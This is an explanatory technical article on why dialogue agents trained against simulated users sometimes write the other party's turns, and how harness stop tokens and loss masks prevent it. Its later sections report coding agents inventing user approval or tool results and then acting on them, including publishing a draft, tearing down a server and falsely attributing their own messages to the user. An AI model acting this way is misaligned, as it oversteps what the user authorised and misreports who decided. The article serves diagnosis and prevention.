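# When a dialogue agent writes the other party's turns in simulator-based training, and how to prevent it

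## How an agent is trained against a simulated user

A dialogue agent is a language model that talks with a person to get something done, such as booking a train or changing an order. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the *reward*), and an update to the model's weights makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. A second language model, the *user simulator*, usually plays the user, and software joins the text from both models into one record. A fault can occur in this setup when the policy writes the user's lines as well as its own, and the training procedure scores the result as if it were a normal conversation.

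Older dialogue systems gave the agent no room to write the user's turns. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) trained a restaurant-booking agent whose policy picked one of six actions at each turn, such as "ask reservation info" or "goodbye", and a template turned that action into a sentence. None of the six actions contained anything a user would say, so the policy could not speak for the user whatever the reward encouraged. Shi and colleagues kept the set of actions small partly because earlier policies that chose individual words had shown degenerate behaviour. Today's agents choose individual tokens, which are words or word fragments.

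### One stream of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software samples one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A chat model works the same way. Its messages appear separately on a screen, but software joins them into one sequence before the model processes them. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 2* for the RLHF Book describes the entire history of a conversation as one packed token sequence. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a Japanese language model, lists what the developer must decide when joining the messages: how to represent the speakers, and which prefixes and separators to put between their messages.

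Most developers mark turns with two devices. A *role marker* is a token, or a short run of tokens, that labels the text after it as user, assistant or tool. An *end-of-turn token* ends that text and passes control to the other side. Early chat formats used ordinary words as markers. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on Alibaba's model family, one of the first came from Anthropic and put "human" or "assistant" before each message. Because these words are common, a model might confuse a label with the same word in running text. The Qwen developers therefore adopted OpenAI's ChatML format, whose start and end tokens do not appear in pretraining text. No single standard has emerged since, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records entirely different token sequences for the same role in different model families.

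The *harness* stops sampling when the end-of-turn token appears. It is the software that runs the model, inserts the other side's messages and carries out actions. In a table of common tokens, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "stops generation" as the purpose of the closely related end-of-sequence token. That is a fair description of the whole system, although the token does not halt anything by itself. Developers can also give the harness a *stop sequence*, a string at which it halts generation even if the policy has not produced an end-of-turn token.

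### Why a model plays the user

People are the natural training partners for an agent that will serve them, but reinforcement learning requires many conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that developers have limited access to human users, and that simulation is cheap and spares people from dealing with a half-trained model. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) add in *MIMESIS* that human conversations are hard to reproduce.

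Their own training run, published in October 2026, had 100 steps. In each step, the agent attempted a batch of 64 tasks eight times each, making 512 conversations per step and about 51,000 for the run. The eight attempts at a task have to start from the same situation, which is easier to arrange with a program than with a person.

Phan and colleagues built the simulator, MIMESIS, before they trained any agent. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict the human's next message, using 21.2 million examples from human–assistant conversations. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded their reasons for what they wrote, so that the simulator produces a private thought before each message. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward realistic behaviour, such as adding requirements late or declining to answer a clarifying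 question.

In the second stage, they froze the weights of the 9-billion-parameter simulator and had a separate agent, Qwen3-8B, converse with it. The agent receives the simulator's messages but not its thoughts. The tasks come from *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced eight environments for this sort of training. In the travel environment, the agent has to find out a traveller's preferences and recommend a booking.

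The choice of simulator affects how hard the task is. Phan and colleagues report that a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with real people on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. With off-the-shelf frontier models in the user's role, the same agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4%. An agent trained against MIMESIS had a mean score of 29.5 across the eight environments, compared with 26.1 for one trained against GPT-5.5. That comparison used nine simulators that were not used in training, but no real people.

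Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with 283 people. An assistant trained against a model that only role-played a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained starting model, no better than chance. An assistant trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. Training against a simulated user can therefore improve how an assistant performs with real users, at least for the small assistants in that experiment, but the gain is moderate and depends on the simulator.

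### One training step

Each conversation starts from a task and a goal that only the simulator receives, for example a destination and a date. The simulator writes an opening message, and then a loop begins:

1. The harness places the conversation so far in the stream and adds the role marker that opens an agent turn.
2. The policy generates tokens until it produces an end-of-turn token, or until a stop sequence or a length limit halts it.
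3. The harness passes the agent's message to the simulator, which runs as a separate process and writes a reply.
4. The harness wraps the reply in a user marker and an end-of-turn token, appends it to the stream and returns to the top of the loop.

One complete exchange is called a *rollout*. When it ends, a scorer assigns the reward, and after collecting enough rollouts, the training software updates the policy. Phan and colleagues end each conversation after 16 turns. Suh and colleagues allow five messages from each side, which is enough to cover 91% of the conversations in WildChat, the collection of real chats they use, but the simulator can end the conversation earlier by emitting a special token. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) also lets the simulator end the conversation with a similar signal and sets a limit of seven rounds.

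In reinforcement learning, the *environment* is whatever responds to the agent, and its transition function determines what situation follows each action. Suh and colleagues describe the user as this transition function, since the next state of the conversation depends on how the user reacts. The description holds only if the agent stops generating at the end of its turn, because the simulator cannot react until then.

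The interface varies. In Qian and colleagues' environments, the agent addresses the user through a tool call, and the simulated reply comes back as the result of that call. The agent uses the same tool to search and to submit an answer.

Scoring varies more. For mathematics tasks, *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Suh and colleagues instead have two language models each score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, then average the scores. These judges also receive the user's underlying goal, which the assistant never sees. Unlike a check on the final answer, which can ignore how the conversation went, a judge relies on the transcript to know what the user said.

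### From reward to update

A raw reward is hard to interpret on its own. A score of 6 out of 10 is good on a task where most attempts get 3, and poor where most get 9. Training therefore uses the *advantage*, which expresses how much better a rollout scored than some standard of comparison. The usual method before 2024, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trained an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method, *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. For attempt *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*, the advantage is

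$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread).

Suppose an agent attempts one booking task four times, books correctly once for a reward of 1, and fails three times for a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. These figures follow Qian and colleagues, who divide by the number of rollouts when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less, as statisticians often do for samples, would give +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of this algorithm, lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that affect the estimate.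 If all four attempts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group provides no reward signal. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The update raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits the change. In the MIMESIS run, once a token's probability has moved 20% from its old value in the favoured direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

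Some turns in a long conversation contribute more than others, so training can credit each turn separately. Phan and colleagues do this with reward-to-go, a scheme from Qian and colleagues that credits each turn with its own reward plus later rewards, which are multiplied by 0.8 for every turn of delay. A clarifying question that gets no reward itself but leads to a reward of 1 two turns later receives a credit of 0.64 before normalisation. This is sensible for an agent that has to learn to ask questions, although Qian and colleagues found that the method of scoring whole conversations mattered more than how credit was divided among turns.

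The stream also contains tokens that the policy did not write, such as user messages and tool outputs. Phan and colleagues keep these tokens as context but use a loss mask to exclude them from the update.

### A booking dialogue, token by token

In a small example of the division of labour between simulator and agent, the simulator's hidden goal is to book a train to York on 14 March, and its opening message leaves out the date. For simplicity, every word, number, punctuation mark and role marker counts as one token, and the agent books the train without calling any tools.

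| Tokens | Content | Labelled as | Generated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens a user turn | user | harness |
| 2–8 | "I need a train to York." | user | user simulator |
| 9 | end-of-turn token | user | harness |
| 10 | marker that opens an agent turn | agent | harness |
| 11–18 | "What date do you want to travel?" | agent | policy |
| 19 | end-of-turn token | agent | policy |
| 20 | marker that opens a user turn | user | harness |
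| 21–23 | "14 March." | user | user simulator |
| 24 | end-of-turn token | user | harness |
| 25 | marker that opens an agent turn | agent | harness |
| 26–30 | "Booked for 14 March." | agent | policy |
| 31 | end-of-turn token | agent | policy |

The policy generated 15 of the 31 tokens, the simulator 10 and the harness 6. The policy generated all the words under agent markers, and the simulator generated all those under user markers. If this dialogue is the only success in its group of four, basic GRPO assigns an advantage of +1.73 to each of the policy's 15 tokens, including the two that ended its turns.

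The policy had no access to the simulator's goal, so it could learn the date in tokens 21 to 23 only by asking and then waiting for the reply. The wait begins when the policy generates token 19, which makes the harness stop sampling and call the simulator.

The fault arises when the policy keeps generating text after its turn should end. For example, the agent asks for the date and then writes the user's answer.

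## What counts as speaking for the other party

A *fabricated turn* is text that the policy writes in place of the other party's words, and that some part of the system then takes for theirs. The other party may be a person, a simulator or a tool. Three conditions have to hold:

- *Authorship*: the policy generated the text while it was producing the agent's turn.
- *Place*: the text stands where the other party's words belong, because the other party was due to speak.
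- *Uptake*: the policy, the scorer or the harness then treats the text as the other party's.

Phan and colleagues give a formal account of whose words belong where. The policy π writes the agent's message *a* from the conversation so far, *H*. The simulator *u* then writes the user's reply from *H*, *a* and the task context *c*, which in the booking example includes the user's goal. In a fabricated turn, the policy writes the reply as well:

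$$\text{real reply} \sim u(\,\cdot \mid H, a, c) \qquad \text{fabricated reply} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid H, a)$$

The context *c* has dropped out, so the invented reply can only be a guess at what the user wants.

A turn is fabricated even if the policy correctly guesses the other party's answer, because the conditions concern where the words came from, not whether they are true. For example, the policy might ask for a date and answer "14 March" itself when the simulator's goal happens to be 14 March.

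### The conditions in the booking dialogue

In the booking dialogue, the policy asks "What date do you want to travel?" and should then end its turn. If it instead writes "User: 15 March" as ordinary text and confirms a booking for that day, the simulator, whose goal is 14 March, never gets to reply. All three conditions hold in this example, and each excludes a similar-looking case.

A simulator's mistake does not count as the agent speaking for the other party, because the simulator wrote the turn. If the simulator misreads its own goal and replies "15 March", the conversation may read the same as one in which the agent wrote that reply itself. But here the agent asked, waited and acted on the answer, so it does not need fixing.

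Misquoting the user does not count as speaking for them, because the misquotation appears in the agent's own turn. Suppose the simulator, playing the user, replies "14 March" and the agent says "You asked for 15 March, so I have booked that." A careless judge might accept this as evidence of what the user wanted, but the user's real words are still in the record, and the user speaks next and can object.

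Requiring uptake excludes attempts that add nothing to the conversation. If "User:" is a stop sequence, the harness halts the policy at that string and calls the simulator, which replies "14 March", so no invented date enters the conversation. Developers may still want to count such attempts, since the same behavior could do damage in a harness that doesn't stop the policy there.

Any one component is enough for uptake. The policy can act on the invented date, a judge can credit the agent with finding it out, or the harness can record it under a user marker. Without uptake, writing the user's words can be a legitimate experiment. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) has models generate text under the user's role marker to test whether they can produce a plausible reaction to an answer. The researchers know the text is model output and study it as such.

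### Labels, quotations and drafts

The easiest case to recognise is a labelled user turn inside the agent's output, whether the label is a special token or plain text such as "User:". The policy can also fabricate a turn without a label, as in "What date do you want to travel? The 15th, good. Booked." A search for role markers would miss this, but it still counts because the policy supplied an answer that the user was due to give. An agent that asks "Why is the slow train cheaper?" and then explains is not speaking for the user. The practical test is whether the answer depends on something that only the other party could provide.

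An agent that says "as you said" about something the user never said is usually misquoting the user, which several evaluations already treat as a distinct error. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a sycophancy benchmark, has a rule against inventing or misattributing what the user has described. In its running example, a user complains that a colleague missed a deadline, and the model fails if it adds earlier mistreatment by the colleague. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), on meeting assistants, has a category for statements assigned to the wrong participant. *ToolTurns* (2026) forbids its user simulator to attribute facts to the assistant that never appeared in the dialogue. In all of these cases, the speaker misreports a conversation that someone can check, but doesn't take the other party's turn. An agent does take the user's turn if it asks for the date and continues in the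 same message with "as you said, 15 March", because it has answered its own question and falsely attributed the answer to the user.

A reply that the agent drafts at the user's request is not a fabricated turn, even if it is in the first person and goes out under the user's name. The draft is the agent's own work, and the user still decides what to do with it. In a test by Pulipaka and colleagues, the user asks for a complaint to review before deciding whether to send it, and a model fails if it sends the complaint without permission. A model that does so has in effect supplied the user's "yes", and the harness has acted on it.

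Private reasoning about what the user may say is also legitimate, and developers encourage it. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), the agent writes a hidden state that lists what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is filling the gap. Phan and colleagues go further with a coaching model that turns the simulator's private thoughts into notes on how the agent could better anticipate the user. The agent speaks for the user when it treats a prediction as something the user has said, for example if the hidden state changes from "date missing" to "date: 15 March, confirmed" with no user message in between.

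### Invented tool results

The same conditions apply to tools. After the agent calls a tool, the next text should come from the tool, and a policy that writes that text itself has fabricated a result.

Existing categories do not always separate a model that writes the tool's turn from a faulty tool. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) defines a "fabricated observation" as a tool returning plausible but incorrect data, but one of the bug reports it cites as evidence is about a language model that ignored the stop sequence "Observation:" and made up the tool's response. The distinction matters because a developer would fix the first problem in the tool and the second in the model or the harness.

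*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows the role of the harness especially clearly. The agents were supposed to write an action, such as a weather query, and wait for the result. But the harness set no stop sequence, and it gave priority to any line that began "Final Answer:". If a model wrote an action and a final answer in one response, the episode ended before the tool ran, and the answer reported the result the model expected. Of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call, 462 had this pattern. Gurram calls the fault a joint product of model and harness. This seems right, because the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% through its native function-calling interface.

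These final answers count as fabricated turns because a tool result was due and the policy supplied it, even though no text carried a tool's label. Gurram's category is a little wider, since it also includes an agent that claims a booking succeeded after the tool has reported a failure. In that case the tool returned a result, and the agent misreported it.

Cases where a tool returns only part of the data are harder to classify. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on such cases, and even the DeepSeek model that fabricated least did so in 27.2% of those runs. If an agent adds invented rows to a truncated list in its answer, this is closer to misreporting than to a fabricated turn, since the real output is still there for comparison, but if it writes a second tool response containing the missing rows, it has fabricated a turn.

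### One model in both roles

Some developers deliberately have one model write both sides of a conversation. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a single model to play every participant, such as a buyer and a seller with opposing goals. The same weights produce every word, so a definition based only on whether "the model" wrote the text would classify the whole method as a violation.

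The authorship condition avoids this by referring to the agent's turn. Jiang and colleagues run the model separately for each participant, with that participant's role description in the prompt, so text from the seller's run counts as the seller's. If the buyer's run went on to write "I accept your offer" for the seller, that turn would be fabricated, even though the same model would have written the seller's real answer in the seller's run.

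Separate runs are not always necessary. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions by writing a search query, the search results and the answer in one continuous output, and the prompt tells the model to produce the results itself. The place condition fails because the training loop has no search engine that should be supplying the text between the result tags. The trained models outperformed baselines such as *Search-R1* (2025), which trains with an external search engine. Fan and colleagues then connect their models to real search. The search engine should now supply the results, so if the model wrote them itself, as it was rewarded for doing in training, they would be fabricated.

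A policy can also be used only to write the user's turns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to make a model's messages hard to tell from a particular user's. Human judges picked the model's message over the real one in 57% of chat comparisons. An agent that wasn't trained to imitate users may be less convincing, but the result is a reason not to judge authorship by style. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, relies on records instead. The software that runs each tool signs a receipt with a key the model cannot access, so a claimed call with no receipt is exposed as invented.

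### Faults that resemble it

Two agents can swap roles while each writes only its own turns. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an accountant is supposed to instruct an assistant. But by the ninth message the accountant is promising to enter the expenses, and the assistant replies "Next request, please." *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer's agent that started to talk like the hotel it was booking with and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. This is bad for the customer, but every message came from the agent whose turn it was.

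Simulators can also switch roles. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a simulated patient sometimes began to speak as the counsellor after several turns. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) had a chat model write user messages and found that the model occasionally answered as the assistant or emitted role markers. The policy wrote none of this text, so the fix belongs in the simulator.

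An agent may also steer a real simulator towards replies that earn reward. *InfoPO* (2026), which rewards agents for gaining information, considers the risk that they will ask vague questions just to draw out long answers. The reward is then misleading, although the simulator still wrote the answers itself.

Ordinary factual errors are easier to distinguish from speaking for the other party. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) imagine a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final and which names France as the champions. The claim is out of date, but the agent makes it in its own voice and on its own turn. *Agent-Diff* (2026) has separate labels for invented identifiers, false claims of success and actions that never took place, all errors an agent can make without taking another party's turn.

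### Training on the user's words is a different fault

Developers can also mistakenly train the policy on words that the simulator actually wrote. This error is easy to confuse with the policy writing the user's turns, because both involve user text and the training update, but the two need different remedies.

In the booking dialogue, the simulator wrote tokens 21 to 23, "14 March." If the developer forgets to mask them and the conversation succeeds, the update makes the policy more likely to produce the user's answer itself, even though it didn't do so in this conversation. A correct loss mask prevents this. In *Search-R1*, the mask is 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for tokens from the search engine. *IB-RL* (2026), which trains two dialogue agents together, likewise updates each one only on its own tokens.

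If the policy writes "15 March" itself, the same rule gives those tokens a 1 because the model generated them. The mask is working as designed, but the invented reply enters the update as part of the agent's behaviour. The remedy is to stop the policy at the end of its turn and keep track of which process wrote each message. *VerlTool* (2025), a training framework for tool-using agents, describes stopping and masking separately. An action that calls a tool ends at a stop token, and training usually masks whatever the tool returns. Both mechanisms are needed, because a stop token cannot correct a faulty mask.

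The faults may still be linked. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, warns that an agent trained to predict tool output learns to write that output itself instead of calling the tool. The training loss keeps falling smoothly, so the developer sees no sign of trouble.

The mechanism is plausible, but such training may still be worthwhile. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared agents that first learned from commands alone with agents that learned from both commands and the terminal's responses. After reinforcement learning, the agents trained on both kept more variety in the later parts of their commands, where arguments and file paths usually go. Training on commands alone made models worse than the base model at predicting the terminal's output, and the paper suggests that this loss may partly explain their weaker results. These results measure prediction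 and exploration, not how often an agent writes the terminal's response instead of waiting for it. A developer who trains on the terminal's responses for these benefits would still need to enforce the end of the agent's turn, perhaps more strictly, since the model has practiced writing what comes next.

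## Why language models can write the user's turn, and evidence that they do

A language model learns to write every speaker's lines before it learns to act as an assistant. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text that includes interviews, plays and forum threads, with the same objective for every speaker. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives "What is 1+1?" and continues with "What is 2+2?" instead of an answer. Early users made an answer more likely by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" before the lines. By the same logic, another "User:" line is a likely continuation once the answer is complete.

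Role markers and end-of-turn tokens have since replaced the typed labels, and developers train chat models further to answer as the assistant. This training does not delete what the model learned about other speakers. A chat model normally stops before writing the user's turn because it has learned to produce an end-of-turn token when its answer is complete.

### How a model learns to stop

Developers teach this habit through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example conversations. They usually count only the assistant's tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction datasets, computed the loss (the penalty for poor predictions) only on tokens after an assistant marker and before the next user marker. With *m* as the loss mask and *t* as the tokens, the rule is

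$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \text{ belongs to the assistant's text} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model is therefore not trained to predict the user's messages. Ye and colleagues see this as one of the main benefits of separate roles, because a model that does not have to predict the user's words can devote all its processing of them to understanding them.

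Whether the model learns to stop depends on which side of the mask the end-of-turn token falls. In the booking dialogue, the agent's first turn consists of the question in tokens 11 to 18 and the end-of-turn token, number 19. Leaving aside the role marker, that turn contributes

$$-\sum_{j=11}^{18} \log p(t_j \mid t_{<j}) \; - \; m_{19} \log p(t_{19} \mid t_{<19})$$

to the loss. If *m*₁₉ is 1, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to stop after asking for the date. If it is 0, the model still learns to ask the question, but this example gives it no training in what to do next. It then has to fall back on earlier training, and in most written dialogue an answer follows a question.

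A developer can make this mistake without editing the mask. Training software processes several examples at once, adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length, and leaves the padding out of the loss. If the end token is also used as the padding token, the software leaves the real end tokens out of the loss too. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025), on models that label the words in a text, warns that a model trained this way "would never learn when to stop generating text". The paper therefore uses a different padding token, puts an end token after every training example and keeps that end token in the loss.

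They offer this as the reason for a design choice, not as a measured result. "Never" is probably too strong for a model that already learned to stop in earlier training, since the omission would fail to reinforce the habit but would not erase it. But in a chat model, the same mistake can affect every turn of every example, because the missing token is the one that hands control to the user.

A model trained to end its turn may still occasionally fail to. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent fails once in a thousand turns and has eight turns in each conversation. About 0.8% of conversations would contain a failure, or about four of the 512 conversations in each step of the MIMESIS training run. A model that runs past the end of its turn may write something other than a user's reply. But an agent that almost always stops correctly could still produce a few fabricated user turns per batch,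 which would then be used in the training update.

### Testing whether chat models can write as the user

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* tested how much of the ability to write user turns remains in finished chat models. The researchers gave a model a task, let it answer as usual, then started a user turn and had the same model continue it.

They tested 11 open-weight models: eight from the Qwen3.5 family, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each generated message was a *genuine follow-up*, one that reacted to something specific in the conversation. Repeating the original task or continuing the assistant's answer did not count. GLM-4.7 produced a genuine follow-up after writing two cover letters: "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further."

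The judge agreed with human annotators, who could not see its verdicts, on 90.5% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.726. This agreement is high enough to compare models, but the absolute rates depend on the judge. On one set of real conversations, a smaller judge from the same family counted 26.6% of messages as genuine, while GPT-5.4-mini counted 18.5%.

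The results depended heavily on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The table gives the percentage of genuine follow-ups for four of the Qwen3.5 models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and instruction-following tasks (IFBench).

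| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K, temp. 0 | GSM8K, temp. 1 | GPQA Diamond, temp. 0 | GPQA Diamond, temp. 1 | IFBench, temp. 0 | IFBench, temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1.0 | 13.7 | 0.5 | 16.2 | 3.0 | 27.7 |
| 9 billion | 0.5 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 19.7 | 2.0 | 36.0 |
| 27 billion | 0.0 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 35.9 | 1.0 | 30.7 |
| 397 billion | 0.8 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 43.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B never wrote a genuine follow-up on GSM8K at temperature 0, but it did so 22% of the time at temperature 1. Taking only the most probable continuation hid this ability. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts at each task, so developers commonly sample rollouts at temperatures near 1. A test at temperature 0 could therefore make a policy look much less able to write the user's turn than it is during training.

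Neither model size nor accuracy on the task predicted how often a model wrote a genuine follow-up. The smallest Qwen3.5 model solved 41.6% of the GSM8K problems and the largest solved 96.8%, but at temperature 0 both wrote genuine follow-ups about 1% of the time. The gpt-oss models were less consistent. The 120-billion-parameter version wrote them only 0.1% of the time on GSM8K, even at temperature 1, while the 20-billion-parameter version reached 47% on GPQA Diamond.

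Ending the assistant's answer with a question sometimes led to more genuine follow-ups in the user's turn. When the researchers added a line such as "What do you think?", gpt-oss-120b's rate of genuine follow-ups on IFBench rose from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7's rate barely changed, and the largest Qwen model's rate fell from 7.7% to 4.7%. An agent that has just asked the user for a date is in a similar position, so asking a question may make at least some models more likely to invent a plausible answer.

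Training a model to converse better also improved its ability to write the user's turns. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples of multi-turn collaboration, with the loss computed only on the assistant's turns, raised its rate of genuine follow-ups on IFBench from 1% to 48%, but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the follow-up rate to 10% and preserved accuracy. Neither procedure trained the model to predict user messages. The researchers call this part of the study preliminary, and it covers one small model, but it suggests that a model can get better at writing the user's turns even when the loss mask is correct.

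None of these figures is a rate of fabricated turns. A model produces a plausible fabricated turn only if it first moves into the user's turn and then writes something a user might say:

$$P(\text{plausible fabricated turn}) = P(\text{enters the user's turn}) \times P(\text{plausible reply} \mid \text{in the user's turn})$$

The experiment opened the user's turn for the model, which set the first factor to 1, so it measured only the second. A model with a rate of 22% might never enter the user's turn on its own, while one with a low rate could still do damage if it entered often, since a reply as short as "yes" or "option B" is enough to authorise an action.

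### How models tell who is speaking

At temperature 0, the gpt-oss models' wrong answers in that experiment were mostly copies or paraphrases of the assistant's answer, written under the user's marker (70.2% of cases). Continuing in the assistant's voice despite the change of label is less surprising if models identify the speaker partly from how the text sounds.

Ye and colleagues tested this idea on the models' internal states. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels: system, user, assistant, tool and private reasoning. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates the label from the model's internal numbers for each token. Because the text was the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels changed those numbers, not what users or tools tend to write.

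They then applied the probe to text from 200 real conversations in each of four models. When they relabelled messages written in a user's style as tool output, the probe still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text was a user's. The probability that it was a tool's never exceeded 20%. In one model, changing the label from user to tool lowered the user probability only from 99.7% to 87.6%. In another test, they removed the labels from a single conversation about gardening, and the probe's average score for the model's private reasoning fell from 85% to 83%.

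So the models did not reliably separate text labelled as the user's from text that sounds like a user's, which shows that a correct label does not guarantee that a model will treat the text accordingly. This could explain how an agent comes to act on something it made up. If it writes "Yes, go ahead" in its own turn, the label identifies the text as the agent's, but the wording resembles a user's approval. Ye and colleagues did not test that case, since they studied text that entered the model from outside, and they tested only models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters.

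### Users report invented messages

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is individual reports. Users posted transcripts or screenshots when something strange happened, and nobody counted the conversations in which nothing did. The reports show that models in deployed products do write the user's turn, but not how often this happens or whether some models are more prone to it than others.

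OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a related fault in speech. In rare instances during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI does not report how often this happened, and imitating someone's voice is not necessarily the same as taking their turn. Because the assistant should speak only in a few preset voices, OpenAI added a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and blocks the output if the voice does not match. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests, but a text agent has no fixed voice that such a classifier could check.

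One of the earlier reports in text is a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*. A user asked Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental to answer questions about a document but didn't supply it. The model answered them, then wrote the user's next message, which said the text would follow and then included it. In another example, the model completed a Spanish exercise, added praise for having used the context correctly, and began the next exercise. Another user added an instruction not to simulate the user's prompts, which helped somewhat.

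These continuations were odd but mostly harmless, because a chatbot does little besides write text. A coding agent can also change files and publish them. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two incidents with Anthropic's coding agent in January 2026. In the first, Dwyer asked the agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. It listed five typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer challenged it, the agent replied that Dwyer had written that message. In the second, the agent failed to complete a flight search and asked whether to run it again. It then answered "That's enough, thanks!" and added that the user would check the missing routes by hand.

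Both incidents meet the conditions for a fabricated turn if the model generated the text, as it appears to have done. In the first incident, uptake was complete because the agent acted on the invented instruction and attributed it to the user.

Other users describe the same pattern, in which an agent asks for permission and then grants it to itself. In one case from Dwyer's follow-up article, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), the agent asked whether to commit its progress and treated its own question as approval. In another, Claude wrote an instruction to tear down a server with an H100, an expensive AI chip, and said the instruction came from the user.

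A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 invented a more detailed user message in March 2026. The agent had asked whether to commit some code and update a file of project instructions. After a background task finished, it wrote a user message that approved both steps and also made a technical decision, specifying which opponent the project should use by default in its experiments. The agent had begun reading a file by the time the user interrupted.

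The post's two writers used Claude Code to monitor training runs in a loop, with nobody typing between checks. At some point, the agent would write a message that began "Human:" and then act on it. Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it monitored the run, and it followed them. The post includes one example from Opus 4.6 and one from Opus 4.7.

In May 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a similar problem with Opus 4.7 in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. After the agent offered a choice of options, a message appeared that read "I choose B" in Chinese, with a date, a time and the tags that Cursor puts around real user messages. The user had not sent it, but the agent responded as if they had. The user's account also showed several expensive requests around that time.

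These incidents all involved the same agent, and the text usually appeared where the agent would expect outside input, such as an answer to its question or news from a training run. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent page about Claude Code, lists a bug report that fits this pattern. The model invented tool output and a user instruction when some of a batch of tool calls had been cancelled or seemed to return nothing. A handful of self-selected reports can't establish what triggers the behavior, but the pattern is specific enough to test.

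### Provoking the failure in Claude Opus 5

In late July 2026, users found they could get a newer model, Claude Opus 5, to write user messages on demand. They sent only something that looked like the beginning of a document, such as "see the below" followed by a dash. The model often continued the user's text instead of asking what was missing.

The hobbyist blog Austin's Nerdy Things tested a similar input in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026). The blogger had Claude run the tests and draft the analysis, and had an OpenAI model check the results. The tests used 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's own interface. With no *system prompt* (the opening instructions that tell a model what situation it is in), a message of three unspaced dashes could produce a whole essay or short story. Ten identical requests produced replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens.

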